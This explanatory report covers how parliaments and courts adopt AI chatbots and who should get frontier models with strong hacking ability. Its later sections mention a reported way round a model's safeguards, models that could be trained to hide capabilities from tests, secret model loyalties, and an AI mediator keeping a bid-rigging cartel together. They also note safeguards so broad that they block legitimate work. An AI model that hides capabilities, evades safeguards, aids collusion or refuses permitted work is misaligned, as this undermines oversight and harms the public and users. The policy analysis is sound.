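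The Senate approved three chatbots in March 2026. All staff could use Copilot Chat, and each employee would also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to the memo published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. But McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that by September, Senate offices still had no authorisation to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI regulation.

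Keeping Pace, a newsletter about technology in Congress, reported that no parliament had formally approved AI agents for internal use, though lobbyists were already using them to monitor policy. Lobbyists have been ahead of legislatures in adopting AI tools for years. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) quotes an advertisement that promised to read the entire annual defence bill, more than 2,500 pages, and pick out whatever affected each client.

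Wilson recommended a fast route for low-risk tools and a full review for those that handle sensitive data, and asked for $500,000 to fund more reviewers and the new system. Institutions can also share reviews. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, lets agencies reuse one another's security work. If a hundred town councils shared a $200,000 review, each would pay $2,000.

Slow approval can damage confidentiality, because staff may turn to unapproved tools. Giving them an approved tool they like is safer than imposing a ban if they would ignore it. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* cites a survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals admitted using AI tools their organisation had not approved. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that one Republican aide in Congress loaded years of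 text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account.

### Giving the tool the right records

An approved chatbot may still lack access to the institution's own records. The Senate's Copilot Chat, for example, cannot search shared folders or email, so staff must paste in any material they want it to use. This protects private material, but staff can't use the chatbot to check whether a minister's answer today contradicts a letter from last year unless they already have the letter.

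This step stalls when nobody has decided who may see which records, or when the records are on paper. In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. In tests, Extract took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. The government planned to offer it to all English councils by spring 2026. A council with 10,000 records could digitize them in about 500 hours of computer time, plus checking, rather than 10,000 to 20,000 hours of staff time. The council could then use a forecasting or planning tool to answer questions about its own town.

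A legislature can avoid a long argument about secret files by first using AI tools on public ones, since laws, bills, budgets and debate transcripts are enough for many useful tasks. Constituents' letters and party strategy need stronger protection, and classified work needs separate systems. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* noted that the Senate's approval left open how staff who handle classified information should use the chatbots.

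### Fitting the tool to the job, and teaching people to use it

The House's version of Copilot will not criticise parties or politicians. This limit makes sense for a clerk who serves every member, but it is awkward for an opposition office, whose job includes criticising the government. The office could still use Copilot to find out what a clause does, but it might need a different tool to prepare the case against that clause.

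US House rules forbid staff from letting AI finalise legislation or make personnel decisions. Most staff who spoke to the Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer) didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined someone for breaking them. One aide pasted Claude's reply, including the time stamp, into the public summary of a defence amendment.

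That mistake was harmless, but mistakes in court can be serious. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later said that staff members had used AI in drafting them and that the drafts had not gone through the usual checks. In England and Wales, judges have had access to Copilot Chat since 2025. Official guidance from senior judges accepts AI for summarising documents but advises against using it for legal research.

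An institution can also ask for too much accuracy. The Library of Congress sought $5.4 million for an AI platform for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. The acting librarian told Congress that the service could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would sit unused. Meanwhile, the service has a backlog of thousands of unsummarised bills.

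Suppose there are 3,000 such bills, 3 per cent of AI summaries contain a serious error, and a ten-minute check catches two-thirds of them. Staff would spend 500 hours checking and publish about 30 summaries with serious errors. That may be better than having no summaries, provided the service labels them clearly and corrects them quickly. The same error rate would be terrible for court rulings, which can deprive people of their freedom or property. A programme should therefore do more checking where a mistake would do more harm.

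Training stalls when nobody has the job of providing it. According to Wilson, the House's centre for AI expertise has had no dedicated staff or funding, and Microsoft delivers the House's Copilot training. A supplier can teach people how to use its product, but has little reason to teach them when a competitor's would be better. Wilson asked for $1 million to set up an independent office, initially with six staff, to train people and answer their questions.

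### Time saved and better decisions

Most programmes measure how many people use a tool or how much time users think it saves. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants across 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months. The government's report put the average saving at 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences during the same months, with less encouraging results. Most users were satisfied, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. Users wrote emails and summarised reports a little faster and better than other staff, but they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

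The two results can both be right. An official may save ten minutes on one email and spend them answering another. People may also remember a document that Copilot wrote in seconds but forget one they had to redo. The department's observations of specific tasks are better evidence of what the tool does well than a satisfaction survey is, though neither trial tested whether ministers made better decisions.

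Outsiders know even less about Congress's use of AI. By August 2026 roughly half of the House's Copilot licences were in use, which suggests moderate demand but doesn't measure the quality of oversight. In the Senate spending data it had processed, POPVOX found no payments to OpenAI, Anthropic or the several other AI suppliers it searched for. POPVOX noted that senators may still be using AI, since the data may not list those suppliers separately.

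A legislature could test an AI tool's effect on decisions more directly by using 20 old bills with drafting mistakes that it later had to correct. It would give the tool to some research teams, chosen at random, and give every team the same amount of time to review the bills. Graders who didn't know which teams had the tool would then count the mistakes each team found and the false alarms it raised. The bills would have to be obscure or recent, because the model's training data might otherwise include later news reports of the mistakes.

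A ministry might check whether its cost forecasts get closer to the final bill. An audit office could count confirmed irregularities per month of work. These measures take longer to collect than a survey, so a programme should record them before the tool arrives. Otherwise, the only evidence available at contract renewal will be that people like the tool.

### What happens when the cheap year ends

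Renewal is the hardest step for a body that depends on one supplier. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop that staff get locked in by habit even when they could technically switch products, because they have saved projects in the tool, learned what to ask it and built routines around it. She warns that agencies lose bargaining power as they become dependent on a tool, and advises them to secure good terms while they can still walk away.

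Suppose an agency pays $300,000 a year for an AI tool with 200 users, and a rival offers an equally good one for $240,000. If each user needs ten hours to move their work and learn the new tool, at $50 an hour, switching costs $100,000. The agency would need 20 months to recover that, so it might stay with the more expensive supplier. If keeping records in common formats cut the time to three hours per person, switching would cost $30,000 and pay for itself in six months.

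The new OneGov deals also replace a trivial fixed price with one that rises with use. For example, a committee with 40 staff might previously have shared in a $1 annual payment for a whole agency. If 36 of the staff now each use $20 of computing a month at list prices and the other four each use $1,000, the committee pays $2,360 a month after OpenAI's 50 per cent discount. About 85 per cent of that is for the four heavy users. If two more people become heavy users, the bill rises to $3,340.

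Wilkinson reports similar warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester. A monthly limit prevents an unexpectedly large bill, but it may cut off an investigator halfway through the committee's most useful work. The committee could instead reserve part of its budget for urgent investigations and review heavy use every week.

An office that buys from at least two suppliers can more credibly threaten to leave one of them. Wilson proposed a $650,000 fund that would let eight bodies supporting Congress each test at least two platforms for a limited time, with the people who do the work leading the trials. Using two suppliers costs more than a single licence and means learning two products. A small office might keep most staff on one tool and have two people use another, so that somebody knows how to switch.

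The contract should also cap the price at renewal, let the buyer export its saved work, and require the supplier to delete its copy. Using a government-run platform does not fully protect buyers from price increases. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA began charging agencies in September 2026 for USAi, a platform it had built and offered for free.

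### When the executive does the buying

Legislatures and courts can use OpenAI's new deal and get the same discount as executive agencies without negotiating, but the deal incorporates the General Services Administration's (GSA's) terms for AI. GSA answers to the president, so a congressional committee that buys through the deal relies on contract terms set by the branch it oversees.

Those terms can affect which tools are available. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to GSA's revised draft of a standard AI clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A dispute between a supplier and the executive could also affect availability. Anthropic signed its second OneGov deal during a legal battle with the Pentagon, but a legislature could not count on a deal going ahead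 in every dispute.

Parliaments with less money may depend on the executive even more. In March 2025 the secretariat of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, agreed to work with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology on an AI system called Sansad Bhashini. It was meant to translate debates and documents between India's languages, transcribe speeches and answer questions about parliamentary procedure. Translation could greatly help members who are not comfortable in English or Hindi. But because a government ministry is helping to build the system, parliament should control the records of what members ask it. Otherwise, a ministry could learn before a debate which clauses worry the opposition.

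A separate budget gives a legislature more independence. Wilson's three requests come to $2.15 million, or about $5,000 for each voting member of the House, although some of the money would go to bodies that serve both chambers. The legislature also needs its own contract, its own account with the supplier and a cross-party group to decide which tools it allows. Each office could be entitled to the same allowance, so that the majority can't underfund the opposition.

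Buying separately can cost more. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, argues that fragmented purchasing weakens the government's bargaining power and leaves agencies with inconsistent terms. A legislature that lost a 50 per cent discount would pay twice as much for the same usage. It may be able to keep most of the benefit by accepting GSA's price while insisting on its own rules about data, permitted uses and cancellation. If GSA refused, paying more might well be worth it for the committees that investigate the executive.

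### An 800-page bill in 48 hours

In Congress, huge bills often arrive only hours before a vote, according to the Washington Examiner. Suppose a ten-person opposition research office gets an 800-page bill 48 hours before the debate. If everyone works ten hours a day, the office has 200 hours of staff time to review it.

Reading the bill carefully at ten minutes a page would take 133 hours. The staff would then have to compare the most important provisions with existing law, because a line such as "in section 12, replace 'must' with 'may'" can't be understood without the text it amends. If 60 provisions matter and each comparison takes 45 minutes, that would take another 45 hours, leaving the office 22 hours to draft amendments and brief its members. Each person would have read only a tenth of the bill, so the office might miss that page 112 changes the effect of page 643.

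An AI tool can divide a bill into its provisions, perhaps 400 of them, and make a table of what each one changes, who gains new powers, what it costs and when it takes effect. It can insert the changes into the existing law, so that staff can read the law as it would stand if the bill passed. It can also trace defined terms throughout the text and list provisions missing from the government's summary.

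Suppose page 112 of a bill adds data centres to the definition of "essential facility", and page 643 exempts essential facilities from local planning approval. Together, these provisions would stop a town council from blocking a data centre, though neither mentions towns. A tool that traces each defined term through the bill has a good chance of finding this, while two tired people reading different chapters could easily miss it.

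The office should make the tool give a page number and an exact quotation for every claim. A simple program can then catch invented quotations within seconds by checking that each one appears in the bill. The program can't check whether the tool understood the text, so a person must compare every important finding with the bill and the current law.

Suppose the tool flags 80 provisions, including 20 false alarms. Staff should also read some of the 320 it didn't flag. If the tool missed ten important provisions, a random sample of 50 would have about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one. If staff found one, the office could change its instructions and run the tool again. If the tool missed only one, the chance of finding it would be 16 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good test of whether the tool is working, but it can't guarantee that the tool has caught every important provision.

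| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and run the tool | 0 | 4 |
| Read the whole bill | 133 | 0 |
| Compare important or flagged provisions with current law | 45 | 60 |
| Read a sample of the other provisions | 0 | 8 |
| Left for amendments, questions and briefings | 22 | 128 |

The computing is cheap. If a page holds 350 tokens, the bill is 280,000 tokens long, and the laws it amends might be five times as long. Reading all of it once and writing 100,000 tokens of analysis would cost about $17 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The office could run the analysis five times for less than $100, or run it on a second company's model as well and concentrate on where the two analyses differ.

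Most of what the office needs, it must arrange before the bill arrives:

- approval to use the tool, which may take a year
- a current electronic copy of the law
- a list of questions to ask about any bill, such as who gets new powers and who can appeal
- practice on an old bill whose problems the staff already know
- telephone numbers for lawyers, engineers and local officials who can explain what a provision would do in practice
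- a rule about what staff may upload, since the bill is public but the party's plans for opposing it are not

The members also have to decide which findings to raise in the debate. Their office may confirm 60 important changes, but they might have time for only six. An economist could tell them which change costs the most, and a councillor might know which one voters would care about. The parliament's legal drafters should check any amendment before the members submit it.

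The tool frees 106 hours in this example. An extra day before the debate would give the office another 100 hours, without the risk that a model overlooks a clause. It would also help offices that have no AI tools. A parliament that wants better scrutiny should therefore buy licences and also set a minimum reading period that the governing party can't easily waive.

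## Who should get systems judged too dangerous for general release

Parliaments can buy only the AI systems that developers are willing to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to release it to the public. A general release would have given criminals the same ability, but holding the model back meant that only Anthropic and the organisations it chose had access to it.

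### A hacker and an adviser in one model

Anthropic built the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for general use. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. For example, the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, and combined them to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

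An opposition office needs a skill similar to hacking to notice that pages 112 and 643 of a bill together stop a council from blocking a data centre. In both cases, the model has to read a long text closely, track how distant parts affect each other, and find a combination that most readers would miss. Withholding a model because it can hack therefore also withholds its help with tasks like reading bills, unless the developer can separate the two uses. Developers try to do this with safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

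### Sharing rules for four capabilities

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that developers share each capability as widely as is safe, so that a few people cannot use exclusive access to seize power.

| Capability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Usually everyone. If that would cause too much misuse or disruption, the developer's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | It is mostly beneficial, and sharing it keeps one actor from getting far ahead |
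| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military | They can fix flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Otherwise someone could build a model with a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect |
| Military | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | It is too dangerous to share widely or to leave to one office |

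Forethought also wants several parties to monitor the defenders, since someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it.

These rules can conflict when a general model is excellent at both strategy and hacking. The rule for strategy favours releasing it, while the rule for hacking favours waiting. A developer that can't separate the two abilities has to break one of the rules.

### Nobody, one actor, several or everyone

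Forethought compares how four levels of access affect the risk of a coup by someone who has the capability and the risk of the capability spreading to terrorists or hostile states.

If nobody has access, including the developer's chief executive, the risks of a coup and of misuse are both low as long as the safeguards hold. But if one person bypasses them, that person alone has the capability. Forethought strongly recommends against giving access to just one actor, because this creates the greatest risk of a coup. Sharing a dangerous capability with several trusted actors lets them check one another, though each additional actor makes a leak more likely. Giving it to everyone removes the advantage of exclusive access but also lets anyone misuse it. Forethought thinks most capabilities carry negligible risk and can be public.

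The case for giving these systems to several trusted actors depends on those actors being independent of one another. For example, ten agencies that answer to the same president provide little more protection than one.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them and promised up to $100 million in free usage. They were to find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

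This closely followed Forethought's rule for hacking but not its rule for strategy, because the partners Anthropic named included no legislature, court or public watchdog. A bank that received the model to check its software could also use it to get better advice than its competitors had, unless contract terms or monitoring limited the bank to security work.

Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some US federal agencies wanted access to Mythos in mid-April. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House then objected to a wider rollout, citing security and computing capacity. By then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was already using the model.

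Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools, while about 200 organisations had access to this one.

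### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner.
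3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

A draft of the executive order had asked for 90 days of early government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not limit how long the trusted partners can have a model before the public does. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

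The order tells officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Every official who helps choose partners works for the executive branch, and the order gives no role to Congress or the courts. It also doesn't mention access for allied governments. In the first stage, only the developer and the executive branch have the model, and Forethought thinks the leaders of either could attempt a coup.

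The tests also cover only hacking. A model that was brilliant at political strategy but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model, so its developer could give it to one party's campaign without using the process.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with abilities similar to Mythos's and safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

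Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government still had some reason to worry, because Anthropic was defending its own product and had written only ten days earlier that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. But the government's order also took the models away from people using them for defence. The NSA was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, although Forethought's rule for AI research relies on employees to help detect tampering.

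On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). About 100 organisations got it back. Fable's users had to wait until 1 July, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so the approved organisations regained access to a frontier model five days before the public did. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing future models, and that Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back.

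OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days later.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest AI models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, reportedly needed government approval through a scheme called Gold Eagle.

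### Gemini 4 Carbon and the position in December

According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to some cyber defenders, with plans to add trusted partners through its Fairwind Program. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary testing. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after the first announcement.

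Carbon's first users gained little advantage in general advice. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 59 on its index of general ability, and anyone could already buy Opus 5.5, which had scored 58. When several developers are this close, restricting one model for two weeks gives its users a very small lead, though restricting all the best models at once would give their users a much larger one.

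By December, Anthropic had largely separated access to its model's hacking abilities from access to its advice. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards against dangerous uses, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6, so the safeguards reduced performance very little on that kind of work.

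Anthropic's customers would have lost more if Fable 5.2 had been kept from the public altogether. It scored 51.4 per cent on a test of business tasks, compared with 42.5 for Opus 5.5 and 31.4 for Fable 5.1. But customers willing to change supplier could have used Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 53.9 on the same test.

| Restricted access | First users | Who chose them | Wait for general release | Legislatures, courts, civil society and other countries |
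|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 11 partners and over 40 others | Anthropic | Never released; Fable 5 followed in June | Linux Foundation and software maintainers; more than 15 countries from June |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | About 100 organisations | The government approved them | No general release; Fable 5 returned in 5 days | US organisations only; no legislature or court named |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | A small group of partners | OpenAI, which told the government | 13 days | None named |
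| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Some cyber defenders | Google | 13 days | None named |
| Mythos 5.2, December | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic, from applications | Fable 5.2 already public | No separate route for legislatures, courts or watchdogs |

House offices can wait a year for permission to use a new tool, so a 13-day delay matters less to Congress than it would to a campaign in the last two weeks before an election.

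### Time to fix the flaws

The best argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders need more time than attackers. A criminal who finds a flaw can use it the same day, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maker, wait for a fix and get everyone to install it. Anthropic reports that these steps, rather than finding flaws, now slow defenders down.

Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to fix a flaw and hospitals take another 60 to install the fix. If everyone gets the model on the same day, and attackers and defenders both find the flaw immediately, the hospitals are exposed for 90 days. If defenders get the model 60 days early, the hospitals are exposed for only 30 days. With a 13-day head start, they are still exposed for 77. A short delay can therefore annoy the public without giving defenders the time they need.

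Qureshi answers the misuse objection by saying that few people set out to do harm. That answer works well for forecasting and fact-checking tools but badly for hacking tools. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a tool to cause serious harm. Ten million users would include about 100 such people. If the tool is a forecaster, the benefits to everyone else could easily outweigh the damage those 100 could do. Even one of them may do unacceptable harm with a tool that can shut down a hospital's computers. If access were instead limited to 50 employees at each of 200 organisations, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 would misuse the tool would be about 10 per cent, even if the vetting caught nobody.

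Safeguards reduce this danger without removing it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way round the safeguards on any current model. Much depends on those safeguards, because in Anthropic's December figures Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on a hacking test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7. Developers can at least monitor a hosted model and withdraw it, which they can't do once people have downloaded its weights.

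Restriction only delays wider access, however. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and Chinese open models were already starting to show comparable skills. The June controls kept the models from criminals as well as from organisations that urgently needed to test their systems, though Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argued that they restricted only the latter. If defenders don't use the extra months to fix their systems, a restriction will have achieved little by the time an open model catches up.

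### Helping a cartel keep its promises

Some tools might be dangerous because they help people cooperate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's warning about small cliques applies to companies as well as politicians.

Suppose five builders are bidding for a bridge that would cost a town $100 million under fair competition. If they secretly agree that one will bid $130 million and the others will bid higher, they can share the extra $30 million, or $6 million each. But any of them could bid $125 million, win the contract and keep an extra $25 million. Because each would gain $19 million more by cheating, they have good reason not to trust one another, and the plan may collapse.

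An AI mediator could keep a bid-rigging cartel of builders from collapsing. Each builder would give the system access to its internal messages and a $20 million deposit. A builder caught planning to bid lower than agreed would lose its deposit, so cheating would no longer be profitable. Giving the town an equally good negotiating agent wouldn't solve the problem, because the town doesn't know the builders have a deal. Spreading the mediator more widely would just help more cartels.

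A developer could train the mediator to refuse illegal agreements, or let a competition authority inspect its records. An auditor with a good epistemic tool might also notice suspicious bids. But two governments using a mediator to verify a secret military agreement would not want an outsider reading the records, so allowing inspections to stop cartels could make the tool useless for treaties. The restrictions of 2026 mainly concerned hacking and biology, so they provide no evidence on how well anyone could manage this problem.

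### Who chooses the trusted partners

Critics of the government's process object most to its secrecy. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting in August to review the draft rules. The administration finalised the rules that month but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that they were still secret in mid-October. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies were eager to become trusted partners but had trouble finding out how membership worked.

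Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a planned exemption for cheaper open models, so the rules may affect these developers less. But a small developer can't be sure it qualifies without reading the exemption.

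Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, refuses the Democratic one, and tells nobody. The think tank is a firm critic of the president, but parties' real need for cyber defence makes the scenario more plausible than it may sound. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic committee's computers in 2016. A party that got a model to protect its email could also use it to plan its campaign.

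The administration has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified. If it published them, developers could train their models to hide what they can do, and the questions might help attackers. These risks don't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners.

### Countries that can lose access overnight

The June order treated a British hospital the same as a hostile spy agency. Tech Policy Press reports that foreign governments were alarmed about relying on American AI, and that cybersecurity leaders urged the administration in an open letter to reverse course. Allies can also help make models safer. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before its release.

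War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses push businesses and governments towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. Lawfare cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The rise began long before the June order, and low prices probably explain much of it, so the figures don't show how many customers the order drove away. A government that lost access to its main model for 19 days would still be wise to look for a second supplier.

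Foreign organisations get some protection from restricted models. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, anyone who installs the update benefits. But a partner in California won't check software that a Kenyan power company wrote for itself. The Kenyan company needs its own access, or somebody it trusts to run the check.

### Criteria, appeals and expiry dates

The government and developers could publish their criteria for choosing partners without revealing the tests. Glasswing's expansion favoured organisations whose failure would harm many people and that met Anthropic's security requirements. Those criteria make sense for a model that is good at hacking, but they leave out small organisations that act as a check on powerful ones. For a model with exceptional strategic ability, Forethought's rules would also give access to auditors and every political party. Published criteria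 could reserve places for them, so that the opposition wouldn't need the president's approval.

An organisation that is refused access should be able to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants courts to review government restrictions and possibly Congress to have the power to override them, though it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. An ordinary court case would take too long. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Carbon lasted 13 days, so they would have ended long before the ruling in a three-month appeal. A small panel with security clearance could decide within two or three days and leave a fuller review for later.

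Restrictions should also end automatically unless someone gives a reason to extend them. The executive order sets a time limit on the government's head start but not on the partners'. A rule could give partners 60 days, for instance, with an extension if they showed they were still fixing serious flaws. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. War on the Rocks calls for the kind of formal review body the executive order avoided creating.

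Monitoring makes it safer to include more users, but it could expose their secrets. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. An opposition party might not want its plans held by a company that depends on government approval. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, which would suit a parliament better. Forethought would want more than one body to oversee such checks.

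For most decision-making, the best remedy is to release a safeguarded public version at the same time as the restricted one. The finance ministry, the opposition and the local newspaper could then get the same advice about a data centre on the same day. This remedy depends on the government accepting good but imperfect safeguards, because no frontier model will meet a demand for perfect ones. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to extend their objections from open models to ordinary paid access, since any paying customer might find a way round the safeguards.

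Strict safeguards also block some legitimate work. Many Fable users complained that its safeguards were too broad, and a security worker at a small hospital might have to go through vetting to test the hospital's own network. A service could do the test instead. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans an organisation's software and suggests fixes, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A hospital could use a service like this to find flaws in its own systems without getting a model that it could use to attack other organisations' systems.
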